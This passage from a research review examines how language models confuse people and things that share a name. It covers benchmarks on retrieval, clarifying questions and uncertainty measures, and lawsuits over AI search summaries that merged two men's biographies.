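Pengpun and colleagues then separated the effects of reasoning and search. They tested two versions of Qwen3-VL, a family of models that handle text and images. The "Thinking" version reasons at length before answering, and the "Instruct" version answers more directly. Each ran with and without a tool that searches Wikipedia by meaning (embedding retrieval). The table shows percent accuracy for three model sizes.

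| Setting | 2B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 63.5 | 76.2 | 83.5 |
| Search alone | 54.3 | 76.1 | 82.9 |
| Reasoning alone | 62.7 | 79.6 | 84.2 |
| Both | 59.1 | 83.7 | 87.9 |

For the 8B models, search alone lowered accuracy by 0.6 points and reasoning alone raised it by 0.7, but together they raised it by 4.4 points.

Search helped more on rare entities. It improved the 8B reasoning model by 18.8 points on entities with articles in the fewest languages, compared with 3.8 points on the whole benchmark. Reasoning without search made no significant difference on any of the lists of rare entities.

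A model can't assess how well a clue fits a person it has no information about. If it has never learned that a jazz trombonist was called Abe Lincoln, more reasoning about the president won't help it identify the trombonist. A retrieved article can supply the missing candidate, and the model can then use reasoning to compare him with the clue.

Search without reasoning can reduce accuracy because it also returns irrelevant pages, which can lead a model away from an answer it already knew. An older keyword-matching search method lowered the 8B Instruct model's overall accuracy by 4.9 points. The same method raised its accuracy by 8 to 13 points on four of the lists based on Wikidata, where the model knew less without search.

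The two versions also searched differently. The 8B Instruct model made more than three searches per item and wrote fewer than 30 tokens between searches, hardly more than the search command. Its queries got longer and more repetitive as it went on. The Thinking model made one or two searches per item and wrote about 1,500 tokens between them. The Instruct model eventually found the right article for more items than the Thinking model did, yet it was less accurate, so it must often have found the right article and failed to use it.

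This finding may not apply to all models. The 2B models did worse with search whether or not they reasoned, and the 2B reasoning model nearly always stopped after the one search the researchers required. A model apparently needs some minimum ability before search helps. The Thinking and Instruct versions were also trained differently, so reasoning at length isn't the only difference between them. Pengpun and colleagues also tested GLM-4.6V-Flash, a model from another family. Adding search to its reasoning mode helped on all 15 rare lists but lowered its overall score by 2.7 points. Its non-reasoning mode couldn't keep up the search process, so they couldn't repeat the full comparison.

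### The errors that remained

The best system, which combined reasoning and search, still made 841 errors. In 72% of them, its searches never returned the right article. In another 23.5%, the model considered the right entity in its reasoning and then rejected it.

The search engine is only partly responsible for the 72%, because the model writes the queries. In one Japanese text, the character 米 was a newspaper abbreviation for the United States. The model took it for a surname and searched for "Mi surname", which would not have returned the United States on any search engine. The model had effectively chosen a referent before it saw any documents, much as GPT-5 sometimes did when it never looked into the second film.

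Another error looks more like popularity bias. For the mention "Kinabalu", the model chose the city of Kota Kinabalu, but the right answer was a parliamentary constituency in Malaysia. The search returned the city first and the constituency ninth, so the order of the results may have influenced the model as much as the city's fame.

Pengpun and colleagues classed 13% of the errors as this kind of failure to pick the right one of several related entities. Such failures made up a smaller share of the errors on rare entities (9.0%) than on the rest (16.3%), but the system got 31.1% of its answers on rare entities wrong, compared with 8.4% on the rest. The failures were therefore about twice as common on rare entities, occurring in 2.8% of answers compared with 1.4%.

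### When nothing points to a second bearer

Newer models can be very careful with shared names if they are given evidence that more than one person or thing has the name. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models to do things like cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva when the database held two reservations under that name. They varied what the search tool returned and recorded how often the model went ahead with an irreversible action. The newest models tested were Claude Opus 5.5 and two versions of GPT-6.

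| What the search returned | 36 earlier models | Newest models |
|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80% | 96–100% |
| One of two records, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
| One of two records, and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both records | 20% | 0% |

When shown a count of the matching records, the newest models always opened the second one and then never acted. Without the count, they behaved almost exactly as if there were only one Sophia Silva. Extra reasoning had a similar effect on an older model, gpt-oss-120b. When shown a count of two, it opened the second record in under 10% of runs at its lowest reasoning setting and in over 90% at its highest.

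Reasoning can't help if the tool gives no sign of a second record. Zhao and colleagues prove that if everything a model can look up is the same whether one record matches or two, the model, however capable, will act equally often in both cases until it asks the user something.

Fame plays no role in the records, because the one that appears first depends on the order of the database. A web search, by contrast, may well rank pages about the famous person first. A model that sees ten pages about the president and none about a trombonist with the same name is in much the same position as one that sees only one record for Sophia Silva, unless the question contains a clue that doesn't fit the president or the model remembers the trombonist.

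A stricter lookup tool can remove the problem in some cases. In a simulated shop, Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with the same name and postcode as the person making the request. When the lookup returned the wrong customer first, 13 earlier models changed that customer's account in about a quarter of conversations, and two of the newest models did so in about a fifth. The researchers then made the lookup withhold every account until the user supplied a matching street address. When users knew their street, this prevented the wrong account from appearing, and the earlier models completed 66.5% of the tasks, compared with 66.0% when only one customer had the name.

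## Do models notice that a question has several possible subjects, and do they ask?

When a question could be about several people with the same name, a model can reply with a clarifying question. It first has to detect the ambiguity, and then it has to request clarification instead of answering. Most models aren't especially good at the first step and are much worse at the second.

### Recognising ambiguity without asking about it

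In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie compared whether models notice ambiguity with whether they ask about it. They used 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a collection of questions people typed into a search engine. Of these, 575 are ambiguous and 425 have a single meaning. Ten models answered the questions and, in a separate test, judged whether each one was ambiguous. GPT-5 nano then identified which answers contained a clarifying question.

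The table shows the results in percent.

| Model | Flagged, ambiguous questions | Flagged, unambiguous questions | Asked, ambiguous questions | Asked, unambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5 | 51.8 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 80.3 | 61.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4 | 15.0 | 5.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 65.2 | 60.5 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.3 | 49.2 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 61.2 | 41.4 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
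| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8 | 30.4 | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7 | 61.6 | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 69.7 | 68.2 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.0 | 63.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

Eight of the ten models flagged 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions. When the models were asked to answer the same questions, none asked for clarification more than 5% of the time, and seven did so less than 1% of the time. Seven models answered more than 95% of the ambiguous questions, and the other three answered 86% to 93%.

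Su and Cardie conclude that models can often recognise ambiguity but rarely show it. However, the rates at which the models flagged unambiguous questions as ambiguous suggest that they weren't very good at recognising it either. GPT-4o flagged 80% of the ambiguous questions but also 62% of the unambiguous ones. Qwen2.5 14B flagged both kinds at almost the same rate, so its judgments were little better than chance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet separated them best, but its two rates were only 24 percentage points apart.

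Some of the extra flags may be correct, because annotators can miss a second meaning. The prompt also defined ambiguity broadly, to include any question that could refer to different entities, times or contexts. But GPT-4o flagged 65% of the questions that annotators had rewritten to remove the ambiguity, so many of its flags were probably wrong. If GPT-4.1 had asked for clarification whenever it flagged a question, it would have done so for half of the clear ones.

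Su and Cardie repeated both tests with retrieved Wikipedia passages in the prompt. The models asked clarifying questions even less often, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's rate on ambiguous questions fell from 4.9% to 2.4%. Su and Cardie think the passages signal that a question has an answer, which makes models less likely to call it ambiguous. This fits some of the results, but for nine of the ten models the passages also widened the gap between the flagging rates for ambiguous and clear questions, from 7 points to 25 for Claude 3.5 Haiku. So the passages generally helped models tell the two kinds of question apart, even though the models asked less often.

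The asking rates are only approximate. Su and Cardie told the models to answer the questions directly, which probably made them ask less often. GPT-5 nano's labels are also somewhat inconsistent. It labeled 99.5% of GPT-4.1's responses to ambiguous questions as containing an answer, 0.3% as containing a clarifying question and none as refusals. Under the label definitions, at least 99.2% of the responses should therefore have been labeled plain answers, but only 91.7% were.

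### Shared names among other ambiguities

Shared names cause only some of the ambiguities in AmbigQA. Su and Cardie call this type "Identity" and give the example of Ben Stone, the name of several unrelated characters. They list five other main types, including "Version" and "Scope". "Version" covers different forms of one work. For example, the answer to "Who played Annie?" depends on the film. "Scope" covers questions that leave the level of detail open, such as where the fighting happened in the First World War.

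Su and Cardie took the ambiguous questions that each model had flagged, had GPT-5 classify the model's explanations, and compared the results with human classifications. Nearly all the models cited identity more often than people did, and scope less often. GPT-4 overused identity the most. So when models look for ambiguity, they tend to explain it as a shared name, sometimes where people see a different problem.

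This doesn't show that models reliably notice shared names, because the comparison leaves out every question that a model failed to flag, and Su and Cardie don't give flagging or asking rates for each type. In Sedova and colleagues' yes-or-no test, GPT-3.5 missed the second meaning of most names for which it could describe both meanings.

### Newer models

*Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on AmbigQA. GPT-5.4 asked for clarification on 5.1% of the ambiguous questions, and GLM-5, Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 3 27B did so on about 1%. Its prompts may have differed from Su and Cardie's, but there is no sign of a large improvement.

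Zhang and colleagues also took 250 detailed requests people had made to a commercial assistant and removed information from them in two stages. For example, a request to summarise an article in five bullet points first lost the instruction to summarise and then became "Help me work on this article". At the vaguest stage, GPT-5.4 asked a question 10.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 8.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 3.6%. The models usually went ahead without asking even though these requests don't say what the user wants done, which is a more obvious gap than a second person with the same name.

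A prompt that encouraged questions raised how often Qwen3.5 27B asked them from 2.0% to 47.2% on the vaguest requests, and from 1.6% to 42.8% on the original, complete requests. The model was hardly any better at judging when a question was needed.

*When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) describes similar behaviour with physical objects. If a request could refer to any of several jackets, models tend to pick one without asking. People ask more often, though not every time.

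*Detect Before You Disambiguate* (2026) points out that instead of asking, a model can answer for each possible meaning or say which one it has assumed. A model that does either may serve the user well even if its asking rate is zero.

### A famous candidate and an obscure one

AmbigQA's labels don't distinguish famous subjects from obscure ones. *InteractComp* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) builds that distinction into 210 questions. For each, annotators found a little-known target and a popular "distractor" that resembles it. They wrote the question from traits the two share and held back the traits that identify the target.

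One question describes a team sport in which players take turns hitting a projectile at over 100 mph while the other side tries to stop it in the air. The distractor is baseball, and the right answer is hornussen, a Swiss game in which players whip a puck down a field about 300 metres long and defenders block it with wooden boards. The question doesn't mention the puck or the boards.

A model could search the web, ask the user a yes-or-no question, or answer. GPT-4o played the user, had access to the missing facts, and replied "yes", "no" or "I don't know".

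The table shows the percentage of right answers for the eight models that Deng and colleagues tested in every setting.

| Model | No search or questions | Search only | Questions only | Both | All facts supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7.6 | 9.5 | 25.2 | 13.7 | 67.9 |
| OpenAI o3 | 5.2 | 8.8 | 12.9 | 10.0 | 71.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.4 | 7.3 | 12.4 | 10.3 | 70.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 3.1 | 8.3 | 15.2 | 11.7 | 65.3 |
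| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.9 | 7.3 | 15.7 | 7.5 | 59.1 |
| GLM-4.5 | 2.4 | 6.7 | 14.3 | 7.1 | 64.8 |
| Kimi K2 | 1.4 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 6.5 | 53.4 |
| GPT-4o | 2.4 | 7.8 | 7.6 | 7.6 | 40.9 |

GPT-5 scored highest of the 17 models in the study when given both options, at 13.73%. The best score with all the facts was 71.50%, from o3. The models could therefore answer most of the questions once they had the missing information, but they rarely obtained it.

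None of the eight models did better when they could both search and ask questions than when they could only ask questions, and GPT-5 did much worse. Models asked more productively without search, perhaps because they could do little except ask or answer. With search available, GPT-5 spent only 31% of its turns on questions, and GLM-4.5 spent 0.25%.

On a sample of 50 questions, GPT-5 scored 14% with a limit of five turns and 20% with a limit of 20. When Deng and colleagues required it to ask at least eight questions before answering, it scored 40%. Requiring a minimum number of questions helped other models less. Claude Sonnet 4's best score rose from 8% without a minimum to 18% with one, and GPT-4o mini didn't improve. Without a minimum, GPT-4o mini asked 269 times on 50 questions, more than twice as often as GPT-5, but a smaller share of its questions were useful.

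The instructions also barred models from asking the user to confirm a complete answer or an entity's name, so they could not ask the most natural kind of question about a shared name, like "Do you mean baseball?" They had to ask about traits instead, such as whether the projectile was a ball.

Deng and colleagues sorted the errors of three models by how they arose. In 70.5% of its failures, GPT-5 answered after asking little or nothing. In 87.8% of its failures, Claude Sonnet 4 asked and searched but still settled on a wrong candidate. Deng and colleagues don't report how often the wrong answers were the popular distractor.

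In the one failure described in full, the model asked whether the projectile in the hornussen question was a ball, and the user said no. After learning that it was a puck that players hit with sticks, the model searched for sports like hockey and answered "Ice Hockey". Its questions had ruled out baseball, but it then chose another famous sport.

The low scores don't represent ordinary questions. Deng and colleagues screened the set with GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4, and revised any question that at least two of them could answer without asking the user. This removed many of the questions on which a good guess would have succeeded, so a model that rarely asks was bound to do badly. The screening also weakens their finding that models made almost no progress on these questions over 15 months, because two of the screening models are among the newer ones in that comparison.

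### Searching on instead of asking

A wrong choice can do more damage when later steps depend on it. Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Search Agents Should Ask*, tested this with DiscoBench, a set of 211 questions that take several searches to answer. Most are in Chinese. In 176 of the questions' 463 ambiguities, several entities fit one description. The rest involve factual mistakes in the question, different versions of something, or different criteria for a ranking.

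One question starts from an award-winning game by the studio Pathea, then asks about the publisher of an earlier game in the series and another of that publisher's games. Two Pathea games, *My Time at Portia* and *My Time at Sandrock*, have won awards. A model that picks the wrong one may continue through the remaining steps without any sign of a mistake. Here, though, a careful reader could choose without asking, because the question says the game is a sequel, and *Sandrock* is the sequel to *Portia*.

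Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro scored highest, answering 43.1% of the questions correctly, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 40.8% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 39.8%. On versions of the questions without the ambiguity, Doubao scored 71.4% and Gemini 81.0%.

Tao and colleagues then added a reminder to watch for ambiguity and ask when necessary. Across ten models, average accuracy rose from 28.6% to 33.7%. The score for identifying the ambiguities rose much more, from 45.3 to 64.9 out of 100. Gemini's accuracy increased by 12 points, but Claude Opus 4.7's fell slightly, even though it asked nearly twice as many questions. More reasoning before each step also helped Doubao, which recognised 47% of the ambiguities at its high reasoning setting and 37% at its medium one.

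Tao and colleagues studied what happened when models didn't ask. They took 146 ambiguous steps that nine models all reached and grouped the attempts by what each model did.

| Behaviour at an ambiguous step | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Up to three searches, then a guess | 56.5% |
| More than three searches, then a guess | 51.9% |
| Search, then a question to the user | 93.4% |

Tao and colleagues interpret the middle row as models failing to ask when they are uncertain. They think repeated searching often means that a model has already found several candidates. But models may also search longer on harder steps, which would lower the success rate even if the extra searches did no harm. The difference is under 5 points on average, and it is reversed for MiniMax M2.7. The high success rate after asking is much less surprising, because the simulated user answered a well-aimed question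 with a clue designed to resolve the ambiguity.

The models asked far more often here than on AmbigQA. Depending on the model, they asked the user a question after searching in 23% to 55% of these steps, but they hardly ever asked before searching. Asking was one of the actions they could choose, and their searches could turn up several candidates.

Tao and colleagues found that entity ambiguities were among the harder types to detect. A factual mistake often conflicts with the search results, which gives the model a reason to stop. When two entities both fit the description, there is no such conflict, and the model can follow either one. The same should be true when two people share a name and the question fits both. However, InteractComp and DiscoBench use shared descriptions rather than shared names, so neither measures how often a model asks which Abe Lincoln the user means.

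### When the questions contain shared names

Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, come closer. About three-quarters of the general-knowledge questions in their benchmark come from AmbigDocs, which Lee and colleagues built from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages. For each question, Ta, Nguyen and colleagues randomly chose one of the possible meanings as the user's. The model could ask the user, played by GPT-5 nano, up to five questions before answering.

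Most of the models asked between one and two questions per dialogue and identified the right meaning 64% to 84% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with an average of 1.4 questions. K2-V2 almost never asked anything and was right 39% of the time.

In Ta and colleagues' test, GPT-4.1 asked an average of 1.2 clarifying questions per dialogue and was right 79% of the time. In Su and Cardie's test, the same model asked for clarification on 0.3% of the ambiguous questions. The difference must come from the tests. Ta and colleagues kept only questions whose wording makes the ambiguity apparent, and their dialogue format presumably encouraged models to ask.

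They also removed questions in which one candidate overwhelmingly dominates. This is reasonable for a test of whether models ask, because a guess is usually right in those cases, but it excludes many of the names for which a bias toward the famous bearer would matter most. A question about "Abe Lincoln", for example, would probably have been removed. The results show that models can ask sensible questions about shared names, but not that they would do so when one bearer is much better known.

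### Asking about the right thing and still answering wrongly

*FinInteract* (Wang, Kwok and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models use the replies they get. Its 173 questions about company accounts always name the company unambiguously but leave unclear which figure is meant. For example, Meta's operating income in 2023 was $46.75 billion for the whole company and $62.87 billion for the division that includes its main apps. Each question has an intended reading and a default one, which is supposed to be what a non-expert would assume.

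In a smaller pilot test, when GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5 asked a question, it was nearly always about a real ambiguity. But the option of asking didn't improve their accuracy. They gave the intended figure 30% and 44% of the time, compared with 36% and 46% with search alone. When Wang and colleagues told five other models the intended reading, each answered at least 90% of the full set correctly.

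Requiring more clarifying questions lowered GPT-5's score, the opposite of the effect in InteractComp. The model scored 20.2% when it could ask freely and 1.5% when it had to ask four rounds of questions. The format may partly explain this, since models could ask only yes-or-no questions. Human annotators who tried 50 of the test questions asked for clarification on every one and scored 30%.

Unlike InteractComp, FinInteract by Wang and colleagues compares how often models gave the default reading and the intended one. When GPT-4o could search but not ask questions, it gave the default figure 37.0% of the time and the intended one 12.1%. When GPT-5 could ask questions, it gave the intended figure 20.2% of the time and the default one 12.1%.

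Part of GPT-4o's preference comes from the study's design, because Wang and colleagues rejected questions that a model could often answer as intended without further context. The defaults are also debatable. For Meta, the default is the apps division's figure, although someone asking about Meta's operating income would more naturally mean the whole company.

### Why do models answer when they could ask?

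Su and Cardie, as well as Zhang and colleagues, suggest that training rewards direct answers. After a model has learned from ordinary text, developers commonly train it further on pairs of responses so that it responds more like the preferred one in each pair. Most of these comparisons cover a single exchange. An answer can look helpful immediately, but a clarifying question becomes useful only after the user replies, and the comparison ends before then.

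*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023) searched UltraFeedback, a dataset of preferred and rejected responses, for questions of any kind. It found them in 13.77% of the preferred responses and 18.35% of the rejected ones.

They then trained a small model, Mistral 7B, on these comparisons. At ten points during training, they had it play the supporter in real emotional-support conversations and checked whether it asked for clarification where the human supporter had. Agreement with the human supporters fell as training went on (correlation −0.78). An earlier stage of training, on example conversations, had no clear effect.

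But the model didn't ask for clarification less often after the comparison training. Clarifying questions went from 0.47% of its turns to 0.93%, a change too small to mean much. Human supporters asked them in 3.05% of turns. The model's other follow-up questions fell from 20% to 16%. So the experiment supports the idea that this kind of training makes a model's questions less like a person's, but it is weak evidence that training suppresses clarifying questions in particular. The model is also old and small, and the conversations didn't involve shared names.

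Zhang and colleagues' results fit the training explanation too. Larger models didn't consistently ask more than smaller ones. Qwen3.5 27B normally didn't ask, but a prompt made it ask often, so it had the ability. The same prompt also made it ask about many requests that were already complete. In Su and Cardie's test, eight of the ten models flagged more than 40% of the unambiguous questions. If training simply rewarded asking, models like these would probably ask too much.

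A model may also settle on one meaning before it has any reason to ask. *Detect Before You Disambiguate* makes this argument about methods that detect ambiguity by having a model rephrase the question, since the model must first understand the question, which already involves choosing a meaning. If the same thing happens when a model answers, it rules out the trombonist before it considers whether to ask about him.

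## Why is a confident answer about the wrong person hard to catch?

If a model doesn't ask who the user means, the user has to spot a wrong choice from the answer itself. This is difficult because everything in the answer can be true of a real person who isn't the one the user meant. Such an answer may have none of the signs that often expose invented facts, such as a book that no library holds or a date that changes when someone asks again.

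### Three checks on one reply

Suppose a collector is filling in a table of jazz trombonists and asks a model, "Where was Abe Lincoln born?" The model replies that Abe Lincoln was born in Hardin County, Kentucky, and links to a Wikipedia article. The trombonist was born in Lancaster, Pennsylvania. The collector doesn't recognise the county and decides to check.

Looking up the fact doesn't expose the mistake. A search for "Abe Lincoln Hardin County" returns many pages that support the model's answer. The search terms include that answer, so they select pages about whichever Abe Lincoln it fits.

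Asking the model again will probably produce the same reply, because whatever produced the answer about the president the first time hasn't changed. Asking it to confirm the answer is no better, because the models Sedova and colleagues tested often rejected facts they had just generated about the right person.

The linked article also supports the answer, since it gives Hardin County as the birthplace. Following the link is the most useful of the three checks, because anyone who reads the page will see that it is about a president. But software that checks citations usually only compares a sentence with the cited page. Even a careful reader may miss the switch when both namesakes are obscure or worked in the same field.

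The statement passes each check because it is true of somebody called Abe Lincoln, but no check tests whether he is the Abe Lincoln the collector meant. People are good at identifying the right person when they can compare the candidates. Chen and colleagues' participants were almost perfect with three articles side by side, but a chat answer normally presents only one candidate.

### When every fact is true

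Researchers often score long answers by checking each fact. FActScore, a widely used measure, is the percentage of a text's individual statements that Wikipedia supports. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, showed that this measure can fail when entities share a name. They randomly selected 500 names from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, averaging 4.6 entities per name. For each name, they gave models the top five passages from a Wikipedia search and asked for a short biography with citations.

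Llama 2 13B's biography of "Dick Hanley" describes a man who was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth date belongs to a swimmer and the death date to a namesake in American football. Wikipedia supports every statement in the biography, so its FActScore is 100%, even though the man it describes never existed.

Chiang and Lee's revised measure, D-FActScore, adds two steps:

1. Group the statements that a reader with no outside knowledge would take to be about the same person.
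2. Find the one Wikipedia entity that best fits each group, and check the whole group against that entity's article alone.

If seven of ten statements about Dick Hanley are true of the swimmer and the other three are true only of his namesake, the FActScore is 100% and the D-FActScore is 70%.

Three annotators scored 300 biographies by hand, 100 from each of three models. The last two columns of the table give the average number of people a reader would think each text described and the average number of people whose facts it contained.

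| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | Apparent people | Actual people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 98.3 | 92.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8 | 78.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9 | 83.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

Llama scores higher than Tulu under the ordinary method but lower under the revised one. Chiang and Lee found that Llama was good at copying sentences from the passages, which earns a high FActScore, but worse at distinguishing between the people. ChatGPT usually wrote a separate biography for each person. The sizes of the drops are approximate, since two annotators agreed on only 74% of the statements they both judged in Llama's texts. These models are from 2023, so newer ones may blend people less often, but the flaw in the scoring method doesn't depend on the model.

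D-FActScore detects blends but not a text that is entirely about the wrong person, because it compares the statements with whichever entity fits them best, regardless of whom the user meant. One of Chiang and Lee's examples is a biography of John Stewart, a Northern Irish politician, which scores 92% on both measures. Both scores would be the same if the user had wanted a different John Stewart. The collector's answer about Hardin County would score 100% on both.

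To catch that kind of error, a checker has to establish who the person is before looking at the answer, as Li and Shi did, and then use only sources about that person. Checking only for the most famous person with the name wouldn't be enough. Some of the biographies in Chiang and Lee's study covered a single person although the search had returned passages about several, and in those cases the models chose the person with the most page views only 45% to 55% of the time. With documents in the prompt, a model could easily describe the famous person instead of a lesser-known one, or the reverse.

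Citation scores have the same weakness in principle. Citation recall is the percentage of sentences supported by the documents they cite, and it also treats each sentence separately. A biography of "Dick Hanley" could cite the swimmer's article for the birth and the other man's for the death, and still score 100%. Chiang and Lee didn't observe this because their models' citation recall was only 55% to 73%. Better citations would make the problem more visible in the scores of models that blend people.

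### What repeated answers measure

Software can also automate asking again. It asks a model the same question many times, groups the replies that mean the same thing, and treats disagreement between the groups as a sign of uncertainty.

Suppose a model has learned both Lincolns' birthplaces, but takes "Abe Lincoln" to be the president 95 times in 100. Somebody who asks five times has a 77% chance of getting Kentucky every time. The entropy of the answers, a standard measure of disagreement, is

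−0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.29 bits

where 0 means complete agreement and 1 bit is an even split between two answers. By this measure the model looks nearly certain.

The calculation depends only on how the model tends to answer, so it gives 0.29 bits both on a history website where 999 in 1,000 users mean the president and on a jazz forum where 900 in 1,000 mean the trombonist. The model's usual answer, the president, is right for 99.9% of the first group but only 10% of the second.

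In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) tested how well 16 measures of uncertainty work on ambiguous questions. They wrote 539 clear questions with one right answer, then made an ambiguous version of each by removing a key detail, usually by replacing a specific reference with a vague one. The only acceptable response to an ambiguous version was to ask for clarification, which the models almost never did. A good measure therefore had to assign high uncertainty to nearly all the ambiguous questions and to wrong answers on the clear ones.

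They scored each measure by discarding the most uncertain answers first and tracking how much the quality of the rest improved. A score of 1 means the ordering was perfect, and 0 means it was no better than random. All 16 measures did worse when the ambiguous questions were included. Averaged over five models, the score for semantic entropy, which works much like the calculation above, fell from 0.59 to 0.44. The score for asking the model to state its confidence fell from 0.61 to 0.42, although this was still the best method on the mixed set for two of the models.

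Goloburda and colleagues attribute the drop to the models settling on one interpretation and answering consistently within it. Their plots for Gemma 3 12B fit this explanation, because the model was less uncertain on ambiguous questions than on clear questions it got wrong. None of the five models tested is a reasoning model, and vague references aren't quite the same as shared names. If anything, a name shared with someone very famous would probably produce more consistent answers, since it gives the model an obvious person to settle on.

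### Separating doubt about the question from doubt about the fact

A model should ask a clarifying question when it is unsure which Lincoln someone means, but run a search when it is unsure where Lincoln the trombonist was born. A single uncertainty score that mixes the two is therefore of limited use, and several recent methods try to separate them.

One approach has a model write clarified versions of a question and then answer each version several times. Disagreement between versions counts as uncertainty about the question, and disagreement within a version counts as uncertainty about the fact:

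uncertainty about the question = total entropy − average entropy within each version

Suppose the model writes two versions of the collector's question, one about the president and one about the trombonist, and gives them equal weight. If it always answers "Hardin County" for the president, the result depends on what it answers for the trombonist.

| Answer for the trombonist | Uncertainty about the question | Uncertainty about the fact |
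|---|---|---|
| Always Lancaster | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Lancaster or Philadelphia, equally often | 1 bit | 0.5 bits |
| Always Hardin County | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The top row is a clear improvement on plain repetition, which gave 0.29 bits for a model with the same information. In the bottom row, the model lacks the trombonist's birthplace and reuses the president's, so the ambiguity disappears from the measurement. *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) calls this suppression. It also describes the opposite error, inflation, where a model answers two rewordings of a clear question differently, which makes the question look ambiguous.

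Nahum and colleagues therefore measure ambiguity without using answers. They have a model write clarified versions of the question, group those with the same meaning and measure how widely the groups are spread. Across three benchmarks, their best variant gave an ambiguous question a higher score than a clear one about 63% of the time, compared with 61% for the best method that uses answers. Guessing would give 50%. On AmbigQA, the benchmark closest to shared names, the best method with answers and the best without both scored about 67%. The clearer advantage of the method is that it needs 4 to 26 times fewer output tokens.

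An optional step weights each interpretation by the probability the model assigns to it. This makes sense for a question like whose face is on the ten-dollar bill, since most people mean the American bill. With shared names, however, weighting can bring back the original problem. If the model gives the president 95% of the weight, the score for the collector's question falls from 1 bit to 0.29, the same score that plain repetition gives.

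Both approaches also need the model to generate the trombonist as a possible referent. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the ambiguity in a question from the part of it that a given model can recognise and answer. Its example is "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?", which has one answer for the 1967 film (Sterling Holloway) and another for the 2016 film (Scarlett Johansson). A model that has learned about only one of the films can give only that film's answer.

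Tang and colleagues' method, CircleClar, estimates how many answers a model has available. The model lists every plausible answer, writes a clarified question that should lead to each answer, and then answers those questions afresh. An answer counts only if the model reliably returns to it, which filters out stray guesses. Even the strongest model they tested had noticeably fewer answers available, on average, than the AmbigQA questions allow.

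If a model has never encountered the trombonist, CircleClar would correctly detect only one available answer. Tang and colleagues argue that such a model is in a different position from one that has two available answers, because it has no alternative to act on. That is a reasonable description of the model, but the collector still gets the wrong birthplace with no sign of a problem.

Other methods work with the answers a model has given. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) sorts uncertain cases into ambiguous questions, gaps in knowledge and both. Clarifying the question reduced uncertainty most in the cases labelled ambiguous, which suggests that the labels are meaningful. But the method relies on disagreement between answers, so it has nothing to sort when a model gives five identical answers about Kentucky. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error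 Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that adding a separate signal of ambiguity to uncertainty scores improved error prediction for every model and dataset it tested. Its models learn that signal from questions that people have labelled as ambiguous, and such labels may not exist for a new subject.

### Mistaken identity in search summaries

In 2023, Jeffery Battle of Maryland sued Microsoft over an AI summary in its search engine, Bing, that combined him with Jeffrey Leon Battle, whose first name is spelled differently. Knowing Machines' *Battle v. Microsoft*, an explainer on the case, describes the plaintiff as an Air Force veteran. Jeffrey Leon Battle was one of the "Portland Seven", a group of US citizens who tried to join the Taliban after the September 11 attacks.

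The law blog The Volokh Conspiracy reproduced the error in its own search, described in *New Lawsuit Against Bing Based on Allegedly AI-Hallucinated Libelous Statements*. The material about each man was accurate, but a sentence beginning "However, Battle was sentenced" falsely presented the two biographies as one person's. The summary would have passed a fact-by-fact check, as the biography of Dick Hanley did, but it would have scored lower on D-FActScore.

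No court has decided whether the summary was defamatory. In its *Memorandum Opinion* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland paused the lawsuit and sent the dispute to arbitration because Battle had accepted Microsoft's terms of service when he opened an account.

The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac lost a concert to a similar mistake in December 2025. The Sipekne'katik First Nation, near Halifax, cancelled the booking after its leaders read false information online that he had been convicted of internet luring and sexual assault. According to The Globe and Mail's *Fiddler Ashley MacIsaac has show cancelled over Google AI-generated misinformation* (2025), Google's AI summary had blended his biography with that of another man with the same surname, apparently a resident of Newfoundland and Labrador. The First Nation apologised and Google changed its results. Even after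 the change, searching for MacIsaac's name together with a town connected to the other man briefly produced a summary that attributed a sexual assault conviction to him.

In this case, an obscure man's record became attached to a famous one. This is the reverse of the collector's problem, where facts about a famous man answered a question about an obscure one, but the same bias could produce both errors. According to the Canadian radio station CKOM, MacIsaac has said that the claims came from online articles about the other man. If software links the name "MacIsaac" in such an article to the fiddler, it makes the same mistake as the entity linkers that missed overshadowed people. However, there is no public evidence that this happened. The search may have returned pages about both men, and the model may have merged them without any bias toward the better-known one.

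MacIsaac sued Google for at least $1.5 million, as Search Engine Journal reported in *Google Sued For AI Overview Misinformation*. He dropped the case on July 29, 2026, according to Ridder's *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac ends Google defamation lawsuit*, so it produced no ruling either.

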